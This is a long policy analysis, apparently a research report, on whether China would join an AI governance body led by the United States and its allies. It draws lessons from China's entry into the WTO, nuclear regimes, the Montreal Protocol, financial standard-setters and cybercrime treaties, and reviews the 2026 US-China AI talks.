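Inspectors would at least know where to look for frontier AI. Andrade estimates that about two dozen organisations in the two countries hold the computing power, chips and models at the frontier, whereas some 50,000 exporters were involved when American controls on Chinese goods failed. Andrade also expects shared technical standards to hold up better than tariffs, because companies can't avoid a specification by rerouting their goods. This is only partly right, because a shared definition of a dangerous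 ability stops a developer from passing an easier test but not from testing one model and secretly using another. Andrade also warns that capable models with downloadable weights are spreading, and anyone can run these without regulators knowing.

A government could easily comply with an AI body's terms only on paper. It could require developers to publish safety plans, as some American states do, and then let them treat the plans as a formality. Founders who checked only whether the law existed would repeat the mistake Webster described.

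### What leverage remains after entry?

The United States gave up much of its leverage over China when China joined the WTO. Congress lost its yearly vote on Chinese tariffs. The United States could lawfully retaliate against Chinese violations of WTO rules only after winning a case, and only in proportion to the trade it had lost. China also gained a voice in the body that reviewed its conduct. When the Trump administration wanted more leverage in 2018, it imposed tariffs without waiting for the WTO's approval.

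China's new rights also depended on the existing members. It could bring its own cases, and had brought 17 by April 2018. But the United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear appeals after December 2019. A member that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the vacant Appellate Body. Applicants therefore have to consider whether the strongest members will keep the institution running, as well as whether they will be admitted.

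An AI coalition could keep its leverage over China for longer than WTO members did. Tariff access was a single lasting concession, but chips become outdated, and a member would keep needing new ones. If China rented computing power in the founders' data centres, the founders could switch it off. They could therefore deliver these benefits in instalments and stop if China broke the rules. They could not take back technical knowledge or a copy of a model, so sharing those would give up leverage, much as granting WTO membership did.

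A benefit is worth less to China if the founders can easily withdraw it. China would have to consider whether they might cut off chip supplies over Taiwan or an unrelated trade dispute, so it would have good reason to keep developing its own chips. As those chips improved, the founders would lose leverage even if they kept every legal power to stop supplies.

### How far would AI move during the talks?

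METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. An accession that took only 18 months would span five doublings:

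18 ÷ 3.6 = 5, and 2⁵ = 32.

METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours of work on a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A 32-fold increase would bring that to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The founders would begin talks when AI systems can do a few days' work and finish when they can do a large project.

Eighteen months would also be very fast. The quickest WTO accession, Kyrgyzstan's, took nearly three years. If a doubling every 3.6 months continued for fifteen years, the length of China's talks, there would be 50 doublings, or growth by a factor of about a thousand trillion. That is not a forecast, but it shows that the WTO's timetable is a poor guide for AI.

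The factor of 32 describes growth in the length of tasks models can do, not in how dangerous they are. The trend could also slow, but even if each doubling took seven months, task length would grow about sixfold during an 18-month accession, enough to make detailed terms out of date.

Tariffs also changed during China's negotiations, but a car in 2001 was much the same kind of product as a car in 1986. In AI, the tests and thresholds in a draft protocol might no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones by the time everyone had signed. Enforcement would have the same problem. China took about seven months to repeal its charge on car parts after losing the case, which was prompt for a trade dispute but is long enough for about two doublings in AI.

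### Which lessons survive?

The most useful lesson is to write down what membership requires. If the founders expect China to stop using AI for repression, or to keep its military projects within the rules, they have to say so in the terms and accept that this may keep China out. They cannot admit China on the basis of a testing agreement and count on membership to change its politics. The terms also need to say what happens after any end date, because section 15 shows that a date settles little without agreement on what follows.

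The WTO's experience also supports choosing terms that outsiders can measure and that some Chinese leaders already want. Tariff cuts had both qualities. Tests for dangerous AI abilities could have them too, if inspectors could examine the models that developers actually use. A new member should not be able to block the findings of a review into its own conduct, although China would reasonably ask that the same rule apply to the United States.

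The WTO's slow pace of negotiation would not suit an AI body. Trade negotiators could spend years on each industry because delay mostly meant lost business. An AI body would need to settle its basic duties quickly and revise its technical limits every few months.

An AI body also cannot rely on complaints filed after a violation. A government that wins a trade case can get an illegal charge repealed, and the damage is usually financial. If a developer releases the weights of a dangerous model, no ruling can recall the copies. For the most serious risks, checks would have to come before training or release, which is far more intrusive than anything China accepted in 2001.

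## When has China joined other bodies whose rules it did not write?

China has joined several treaties and bodies whose original rules it had little or no part in writing, usually after far less bargaining than its entry to the WTO required. Between 1991 and 2009 it joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee on bank regulation. But it has refused to join the Budapest Convention, a European treaty on cybercrime, and backed a UN treaty instead.

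### When does a rising power cooperate?

China's bargaining position may explain this uneven record. In *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?*, Kastner, Pearson and Rector (2016) argue that a rising power's behaviour depends on how good its alternatives are and whether the other states need its help.

| | Others can manage without it | Others need it |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor outside option** | Invest | Invest |
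| **Good outside option** | Accept | Hold up |

A state invests in an existing arrangement when it helps pay for, run and enforce it; building a rival does not count. It accepts the arrangement when it goes along but leaves the work and expense to others. It holds up the arrangement when it threatens to withhold its support until it wins concessions.

In this theory, a rising power's outside options matter relative to those of the established powers. Graduate Institute Library's *E-book of the Week* (2020), which carries a summary of the three scholars' later book, refers to the balance between the two. If a collapse would hurt both sides but hurt China less, China can wait longer.

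*China's Strategic Multilateralism*, by Kastner, Pearson and Rector, distinguishes obeying a rule from "second-order cooperation", the work of keeping the arrangement going. Its theory is mainly about that work, so it is better at explaining how much a country contributes than whether it will join.

### Nuclear rules and reactors for Pakistan

The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Beijing, which did not yet hold China's UN seat during the talks, denounced the treaty as a way for the two superpowers to preserve their nuclear advantage and did not join until 1992.

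The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was generous to China. It recognises countries as nuclear-weapon states if they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and China had done so in October 1964. China could therefore join with the same status as the United States, while India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by giving up nuclear weapons. China did not have to cap its arsenal or open its weapons plants to inspectors. Its main duties were not to help other countries get nuclear weapons, to require safeguards on its nuclear exports, and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

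By 1991 staying out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had become more awkward for China. The killings in Beijing two years earlier had isolated it diplomatically, and inspectors were uncovering Iraq's secret weapons programme after the Gulf War. In June France, the only other recognised nuclear power outside the treaty, announced that it would join. China announced in August that it would too, and acceded in March 1992, a few months before France.

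China went along with the indefinite extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. But around the same time, a Chinese state company sold ring magnets, which are used in enriching uranium, to a Pakistani laboratory outside international safeguards. In May 1996, after Washington had considered sanctions, China promised not to help unsafeguarded nuclear facilities. The promise came from American pressure rather than from the treaty, which has no procedure for penalising a nuclear-weapon state.

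The Nuclear Suppliers Group asked more of China as an exporter. Seven supplier states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan, founded the group after India's 1974 test. It works by consensus, and its guidelines are not legally binding. Since 1992 members have agreed not to sell reactors to countries other than the five recognised nuclear powers unless all of the buyer's nuclear facilities are under safeguards, a condition Pakistan does not meet.

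China moved its export controls close to those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the late 1990s, then applied to join in January 2004 and became a member that May. The members did not rewrite their rules for China, but the guidelines already exempted contracts that a country had signed before joining. China used this exemption for a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, under a contract it had signed only weeks before it joined.

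The dispute began around 2010, when it became clear that China would supply a third and a fourth reactor at Chashma. Beijing argued that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. Washington disagreed, but the group could not rule against China without China's consent. Both reactors were running by 2017, and China has since built two much larger ones near Karachi.

The existing members had weakened their own case in 2008, when the group, at Washington's urging, exempted India from the same safeguards condition. China could reply that the founders made exceptions for their friends too. Since 2016, China has also used the consensus rule to keep India out of the group, on the ground that a new member must first belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China had joined without changing the rules, but membership gave it a veto over later applicants.

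### The Montreal Protocol and the price of entry

China bargained hardest, and most successfully, over the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and foams. Although developing countries with low consumption had ten extra years to comply, China and India still refused to join. Both expected hundreds of millions of households to buy refrigerators, and the substitutes for CFCs cost more and came from a few Western companies.

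The Montreal Protocol's members needed China and India to join. China used a modest share of the world's CFCs in 1987, but growth in Chinese and Indian consumption could have cancelled out much of everyone else's cuts. The members could also put pressure on both countries, because the protocol banned trade in these chemicals with non-members and provided for later restrictions on products that contained them, a serious threat to any country hoping to export refrigerators.

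In London in June 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. The United States had at first resisted a new fund. The members set its first three-year budget at $160 million, to rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China acceded in June 1991 and India followed a year later.

Of the six entries, this is the only one in which existing members made a large change to the original bargain with China in mind. They made the change for developing countries in general rather than giving China a private exemption. The outcome fits Gilligan's argument well, that a reluctant state can accept a looser limit without loosening the limits on everyone else, except that the existing members also paid.

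China became the fund's largest recipient and ended nearly all production of CFCs by July 2007, two and a half years before its deadline. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, were rising again. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace around half of the increase, and perhaps more, to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Chinese authorities raided factories, and emissions fell sharply by 2019. The Chinese government had kept its formal promise, but some producers had violated the ban. Foreign scientists could discover this without relying on Chinese inspectors because the gas drifted across the border.

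### Two clubs that the G7 founded

The G7, a group of large rich democracies, set up the FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering. China first applied for membership in February 2004, according to Central Banking's *Li says China hopes to join FATF*, and became an observer a year later. To become a member, it had to commit itself to the FATF's existing recommendations, take part in the fight against money laundering, and pass an evaluation of its own system (FATF, 2005). Meanwhile, China had helped found the Eurasian Group, a regional body that promotes the same recommendations.

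China passed an anti-money-laundering law in late 2006, before it joined the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in June 2007. Moir reported in *China FATF bid to heat up war on dirty money* that China was drafting the law as a prerequisite for membership. The existing members did not insist on full compliance first. According to Reuters' *China joins FATF anti-money laundering body* (2007), they welcomed "remarkable progress" and a programme of further work, and accepted that much remained to be done.

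FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of China* (2007) found considerable gaps: investigators could not get information on who really owned companies, China had no separate mechanism to freeze terrorist assets in advance, and prosecutors seldom pursued money laundering as a crime in itself. It recommended making it an offence for criminals to launder their own proceeds, which China did in 2021.

By then China was fully compliant with 9 of the 40 recommendations, largely compliant with 22 and non-compliant with 6, according to FATF's *China's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing*. It remained under "enhanced follow-up", which means extra reporting. China still took its turn in the presidency in 2019. FDD (2019), a Washington think tank critical of Beijing, complained that China's own controls on financial crime were inadequate.

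China probably joined the FATF partly to avoid punishment. Caixin Global's *China Needs to Do Better Collecting Data on Money Laundering, Agency Says* (2019) cites a source close to the regulators who said that countries had to enforce the standards because blacklisted countries faced severe sanctions. But that comment came twelve years after China joined. When China became an observer, the blacklist contained only Myanmar, Nauru and Nigeria, so nobody knew whether the FATF would blacklist an economy as large as China's. China also had its own reasons to join, since its big banks were selling shares abroad and wanted a good reputation, and its leaders wanted to stop corrupt officials from moving money out of the country.

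The G7 founded the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Hong Kong soon had a seat, as it already did in the FATF, but Beijing did not. Central bank governors from the Group of Ten rich economies created the Basel Committee in 1974, and it sets the international standards for how much capital banks should hold. China copied parts of those standards into its own law in the 1990s without having any say in them.

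Both bodies opened to China in March 2009. The financial crisis had started in the countries that wrote the rules, and those countries needed help from large emerging economies to contain it. The forum invited all the G20 members it had left out and became the Financial Stability Board that April. This is the body to which Mark Carney reportedly compared OpenAI's proposed forum at Evian. China joined alongside countries such as Brazil and India and accepted the same commitment to adopt standards and undergo reviews. It had no protocol of its own and went through nothing like a WTO accession.

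China has been fairly cooperative inside these bodies. It adopted the stricter capital rules that the Basel Committee agreed in 2010, and the committee rated China's version compliant in 2013. Membership also let it influence new rules. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board required the world's most important banks to hold more debt that could absorb losses in a crisis. It gave the four based in emerging economies, all of them Chinese, six extra years to comply.

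### The cybercrime treaty China would not join

The Council of Europe drafted the Budapest Convention with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa, and opened it for signature in 2001. Members agree to outlaw certain computer crimes and to help one another collect electronic evidence. Other countries can join, and Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) report in *From Budapest to Hanoi* that 78 had become parties by early 2025. In principle, China has been able to join for 25 years, but it is neither a party nor an observer, according to EU Cyber Direct.

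China objects mainly to who made the treaty and where. Zhang and Creemers (2024), in *Towards a UN-Centric Cybercrime Treaty*, reviewed the Chinese legal literature and found that many scholars saw the treaty's spread as a threat to a UN-centred world order. Most Chinese experts also argued that a few Western states had negotiated it and that it served developing countries badly. A more specific complaint was about investigators reaching data stored in another country without its government's agreement, but Zhang and Creemers consider this secondary.

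The same scholars often admired the convention's text. Some called its legal quality outstanding, and some noted that China had used it as a guide for its own cybercrime laws. Their writings are not official policy, but they suggest that China might have rejected the same articles less firmly if the UN had produced them. India also stayed out, largely because it had not taken part in the negotiations, even though it had aligned its law with the convention in the 2000s and stood to gain more than anyone from the convention's technical assistance.

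However, helping to negotiate a treaty does not guarantee that a country will support it. South Africa helped to negotiate the Budapest Convention and signed it, but decided not to ratify it because of concerns about sovereignty. Brazil and Nigeria joined without having taken part in the negotiations.

The convention was also harder to join than one would expect from its number of parties. A country that did not take part in the original talks needs the unanimous consent of the existing parties and a two-thirds majority in the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers. Officials first examine its criminal law and human rights safeguards. China has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the treaties the convention cites as a standard. China never applied, so nobody can say whether it stayed out mainly because it did not want to join or because it expected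 to be turned down.

Instead China supported Russian efforts to negotiate a new convention at the UN. Russia circulated its own draft in 2017. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to open negotiations, over American and European opposition. Russia presented its draft for those negotiations jointly with China, according to the legal website Lawfare. Talks began in 2022, and the General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime by consensus on 24 December 2024.

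China got the forum it wanted but had less success with the treaty's contents. The Council of Europe's analysis, cited by Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, describes the definitions in the two treaties as identical or similar. In the last session Iran, backed by Russia, forced seven rounds of votes on removing human rights safeguards, and only about twenty countries supported it each time. The final text is the first UN crime treaty to forbid governments from reading it as permission to suppress free expression. Western governments had opposed the project but shaped much of it by taking part.

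The UN Convention against Cybercrime is not yet in force. It needs 40 parties, according to UNODC, the UN office that supports it. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories but only three ratifications on 4 December 2026. China signed on the first day, 25 October 2025, according to *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, but has not ratified. India signed in September 2026, according to the database's English page, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia have also signed, but the United States has not.

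China is already trying to extend the UN Cybercrime Convention. Its proposals for an additional protocol would cover online gambling and the deliberate spread of false information with AI, and could make payment and advertising companies liable for crimes they should have known about, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). The European Union, Norway, the United Kingdom and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before any offences are added. Governments have not agreed on the rules for the treaty's conference because they disagree about how far outside organisations may take part.

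More than ten countries joined the Budapest Convention while the UN talks on a rival treaty were under way, and many states have now signed or joined both. This is mildly encouraging for the founders of an AI coalition, because China's WAICO would not necessarily stop theirs from growing. It also suggests that growth alone would not bring China in, since China had another treaty ready to sign by the time 78 countries had joined the Budapest Convention.

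### The seven bodies compared

| Body | Founders | China outside | Rules changed for its entry? | What probably moved China | Conduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Drafting led by the US and Soviet Union | 1970–1992 | No | Isolation after 1989; France's decision; privileged status at little cost | Backed the treaty; some harmful exports to Pakistan |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Seven supplier states | 1975–2004 | No | Standing as a responsible exporter | Sold Pakistan reactors despite objections; blocked India |
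| Montreal Protocol | Mostly rich countries | 1987–1991 | Yes, a fund for developing countries | Money; threat of trade limits | Early phase-out, then illegal production |
| FATF | G7 | 1989–2007 | No | Banks' reputation; capital flight; possible blacklisting | New laws, with lasting gaps |
| Financial Stability Board | G7, as the earlier forum | 1999–2009 | Yes, a wider membership and a new charter | Invitation during the financial crisis | Mostly cooperative; extra time for its banks |
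| Basel Committee | Group of Ten | 1974–2009 | Membership widened; standards unchanged | The same invitation | Adopted the new capital rules |
| Budapest Convention | Council of Europe and four others | 2001 to the present | No | Has not joined | Backed and signed a UN treaty |

The long gaps in the third column exaggerate how hard it was for China to join, because for most of those years it was not interested or had not been invited. After China applied, the Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted it in about four months and the FATF in a little over three years. These bodies had fixed rules, and their members could not each demand separate concessions from an applicant, as WTO members could.

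### Where the theory works and where it fails

Most of these cases test the theory fairly independently, because it was not built on them. The index of *China's Strategic Multilateralism* has no entry for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the FATF, the Financial Stability Board, the Basel Committee or either cybercrime treaty, and lists only two pages on the Montreal Protocol. The ratings of China's position below are rough judgements.

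| Case | China's outside option | Did others need China? | Prediction | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Good | Somewhat | Accept | Good, except on timing |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Good | Yes, as a growing supplier | Hold up | Poor |
| Montreal Protocol | Good | Yes | Hold up | Good |
| FATF | Fairly poor | Somewhat | Invest | Partial |
| Financial Stability Board and Basel Committee | Good | Yes | Hold up | Partial |
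| Budapest Convention | Good | Yes, for worldwide coverage | Hold up | Partial |

The ozone case fits best because China could keep using cheap chemicals, the members needed its participation, and it held out until they paid. On non-proliferation, Kastner and colleagues (2020) summarise China's approach as "accept", with selective investment over North Korea. That suits a country that kept its weapons and left most of the enforcement to the United States. But "accept" could describe China's approach both before and after it joined in 1992, so it does not explain the timing. France's decision to join and China's isolation after 1989 are better explanations.

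The Nuclear Suppliers Group does not fit the pattern well. China was a growing supplier with a willing customer in Pakistan, so it would have been expected to demand a concession before joining. Instead, it joined quietly and later did much as it liked. Founders of an AI body could likewise mistake an easy entry for commitment, because China may find it less trouble to ignore a weakly enforced rule than to bargain over it.

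In finance, Kastner and colleagues describe China moving from accepting existing rules to "hold-up", meaning that it threatened to withhold cooperation unless it won concessions, mainly reform of the International Monetary Fund. They are right that the global financial crisis gave China more bargaining power. But the Financial Stability Forum and the Basel Committee offered it seats before it had to threaten anything, and it then adopted most of their standards. Existing members who see that they need a country may admit it early to avoid a fight.

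China helped Russia create an alternative to the Budapest Convention, and the theory's larger gap is that none of its three responses covers this. The theory treats a country's outside options as given, but China can also work to improve them. Wang and Sampson (2021), in *China's approach to global economic governance*, expected China to keep combining multilateral cooperation with bilateral and regional outside options. A rating of China's outside options made when an AI coalition is founded could therefore be wrong a few years later, particularly if China expects the coalition and prepares for it.

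The theory also leaves out pride and principle. Zhang and Creemers observe that a state may refuse a treaty only because it did not negotiate it, even when it believes joining would serve its interests. India's behaviour over the Budapest Convention is good evidence of this. But China joined the FATF and the Basel Committee, so it evidently sets the principle aside when membership brings enough benefit. The Budapest Convention offered China only modest practical help, staying out carried no penalty, and China could work through the UN instead.

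Climate talks reveal a further weakness in the theory. Zhang (2022), in *China and Climate Multilateralism*, agrees that it partly explains the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, where China resisted binding limits while rich countries were expected to bear the costs. But China also announced a target there for cutting emissions relative to the size of its economy, and it kept supporting the Paris Agreement when the United States withdrew, even though the withdrawal gave it an excuse to do less. Zhang's main criticism is that the theory considers only China's external position and ignores its domestic politics. This omission also matters for the FATF, where Chinese leaders' worries about corruption pushed in the same direction as foreign pressure.

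None of the six bodies China joined made entry depend on its political system, and each gave it formal rights equal to or better than those of other members. The Budapest Convention, which China refused to join, requires applicants to pass a review of their human rights safeguards. With only one refusal to examine, it is impossible to separate the effect of that review from the effects of authorship, weak incentives and the UN alternative.

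### How much can seven cases prove?

China's entry into these seven bodies reflects perhaps five separate decisions, which are too few to support a general rule. It joined the Financial Stability Forum and the Basel Committee in the same month for the same reason, and its entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group continued a policy that began with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Hindsight makes the pattern look neater than it was. All seven bodies became important enough for people to write about, so the list leaves out minor agreements that China ignored and clubs that it might have joined if they had survived. Anyone rating China's outside options also already knows whether China joined. Because China joined the FATF, a rater can easily call its option to stay outside "poor", but if China had stayed out, the rater could just as easily have explained that by the size of its economy.

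China was also much weaker when it joined these bodies. At market exchange rates, its economy was about 7% the size of America's in 1992 and about a quarter in 2007, but more than 60% in 2024. In 1992 it wanted to end its diplomatic isolation, and in 2007 its banks were still new to foreign markets. It now has better alternatives to joining, and other countries need it more, so if the theory is right, it is more likely to hold out for concessions than to accept a finished set of rules.

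## Would China join AI rules drafted by the United States and its allies?

China would probably refuse to join a US-led AI body if the terms required it to change its political system or accept a permanent limit on its AI. It is more likely to copy some of the body's safety tests without joining and to settle other questions directly with Washington. China has signed several international statements on AI that other governments drafted, but none of them limited what a Chinese company could build.

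### What has China signed so far?

| Document | Who led the work | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Netherlands, with South Korea | Endorsed |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | United States | Did not endorse |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | United Kingdom | Signed |
| UN resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | United States | Co-sponsored |
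| Ministers' statement at the Seoul AI summit, May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | Attended but did not sign |
| Blueprint on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | South Korea and partners | Attended but did not endorse |
| Paris statement on AI, February 2025 | France and India | Signed |
| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | Spain | Did not endorse |

All eight are political statements without legal force, so China gave up little by signing them. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to work together on identifying the risks. Britain had invited China to the summit and led the work on the text. So China was willing to sign an AI statement that an American ally had largely written, although it has never joined the European convention on cybercrime.

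The UN resolution is a closer test because the United States proposed it. American diplomats negotiated the text with the whole UN membership, and China co-sponsored the result. That July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI abilities. But each country had a chance to change the other's text before supporting it.

China has been more reluctant to endorse detailed statements than general ones. It did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement, whose signatories agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks. It endorsed the general call on military AI in The Hague but not the more specific blueprint that followed. This pattern is only suggestive, because China did not explain every decision and the United States also refused to sign two of the eight documents, at Paris and A Coruña.

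### How does Beijing describe US-led groups?

In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, China published a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups". Its officials still use almost the same words. When a journalist asked on 16 November 2026 about the American agreement with other countries on AI supply networks, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to "closed and exclusive small circles", according to the Chinese news report *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026).

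Keeping a seat open for China would address the complaint that a group is closed. The complaint about ideology would remain if the founders chose one another for being democracies, as they would under Amodei's June plan. Beijing would find it harder to attack a body whose only conditions were technical and applied equally to everyone.

China also objects on grounds of sovereignty. In a position paper for a UN meeting in July 2026, it argued that countries have a right to choose their own path in developing digital technology, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Requiring a foreign board's approval for Chinese training runs would conflict with that principle. But China has accepted intrusive checks before. It helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into its chemical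 plants, and ratified it in 1997.

Chinese commentators mostly judge American plans by the chip controls. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies accused Washington of "drawing a digital curtain" to split the world market (Global Times, quoted by ChinaTechNews.com). According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and they expected further controls. These reactions to policies meant to keep China out are weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a real offer of membership that included access to chips.

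### What WAICO gives China

China's own organisation, WAICO, makes it easier for China to refuse such an offer. Its membership grew from 29 to 38 countries within a month of the signing in July 2026 and was still 38 in November. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the founding agreement on 6 November. None of the other founders had completed its own approval by then.

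The World AI Cooperation Organization is easy to join. China welcomes all parties, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter, wide consultation and a "people-centered approach", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). None of these broad aims would require a developer to test a model or delay its release.

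The founding members, which include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, can offer China diplomatic support and users for its models. The models may matter more to China's influence than the treaty does. ChinaTechNews.com, citing figures from the hosting site Hugging Face, reported that Alibaba's Qwen models, whose weights are free to copy, had three billion downloads in six months, while Google's Gemma had 418 million in 2026 and Meta's Llama had 227 million. Download counts include automated copying, so they overstate the number of users, but the difference is large.

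WAICO's duties are light enough that China could also belong to a Western-first coalition. Washington would more likely be the obstacle to joining both, since it wants other countries to choose between the American and Chinese camps.

### What could a coalition offer or withhold?

#### Chips and rented computing power

Chips are the coalition's best offer to China. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a Council on Foreign Relations essay written before the May 2026 Beijing summit, McGuire estimated that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms that year. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden, calls computing power the most critical input to AI development.

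China can already buy some American chips under licence. The most advanced of these is the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to its efforts to build its own chips, though he thought those efforts were "probably many years behind". If Chinese companies are buying few H200s when licences are available, the founders would have to offer something better to persuade China to join.

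Rented computing power could be part of that offer. Chinese companies have used overseas data centres to run Nvidia chips without importing them. A US rule requires a licence for advanced chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

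A delay like that would quickly leave a developer further behind. Suppose a developer is three months behind the frontier each time it releases a model. Just before the next release, its best model is nine months behind if it releases one every six months, and fifteen months behind if it releases one a year. Moonshot has an interest in how Washington sees the rule, and it may find other suppliers, but the estimate suggests that the founders have real leverage over rented computing power.

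#### How far behind is China?

AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. That October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and in the spring McGuire had estimated that China was eight months behind. These estimates measure different things, so they do not prove that the gap is closing. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

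Access to American models is a weak incentive for China to join if Chinese companies have nearly comparable models of their own. That access could still be valuable if Chinese developers depend on distillation, which here means training their models on the outputs of American ones. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason China had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. If a coalition demanded that Chinese companies stop unauthorised distillation, they would lose something useful, so the coalition would have to offer legal access or chips in return.

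#### Markets

The founders could also close their markets to Chinese AI services or restrict wider trade. But they would struggle to keep out models that anyone can download, and China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States wanted only to reduce risk, not to separate its economy from China's, so a threat to cut off most trade would be hard to believe.

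### What did the 2026 talks produce?

The American and Chinese governments were already talking about AI while these proposals were circulating. Trump and Xi discussed it in Beijing in May and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials held the first dialogue in September during the eighth round of trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (秦, 2026). Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time.

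Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced the channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China also described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

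*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His warning is a problem for anyone who hopes the talks will lead to membership of an international body, whoever founds it.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* set out a fuller agenda for the next exchange between China and the United States, due in November. The commentary was published by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, and cited people involved on the Chinese side. It expected the two countries to discuss what counts as a major AI risk or a serious loss of control. It also expected them to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government failed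 to report. It called for China to take a full part in discussions of AI and for other countries to have a voice.

Chinese officials who want to agree on definitions of risk and on consequences for failing to report an incident are open to rules in principle, and their ideas overlap with what a standards body would do. But they want to write the definitions together with the Americans, and they could not do that if they were only invited to adopt the founders' definitions later.

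Bessent expected the American side to bring up safety checks before models are released and human authority over important decisions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date, who would staff the channel or what each side should do after an alert. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

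Two days later in Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the account from China's official news agency. Bessent described a firmer result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that a human must always be involved in launching a major military operation. The Chinese account did not mention this. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

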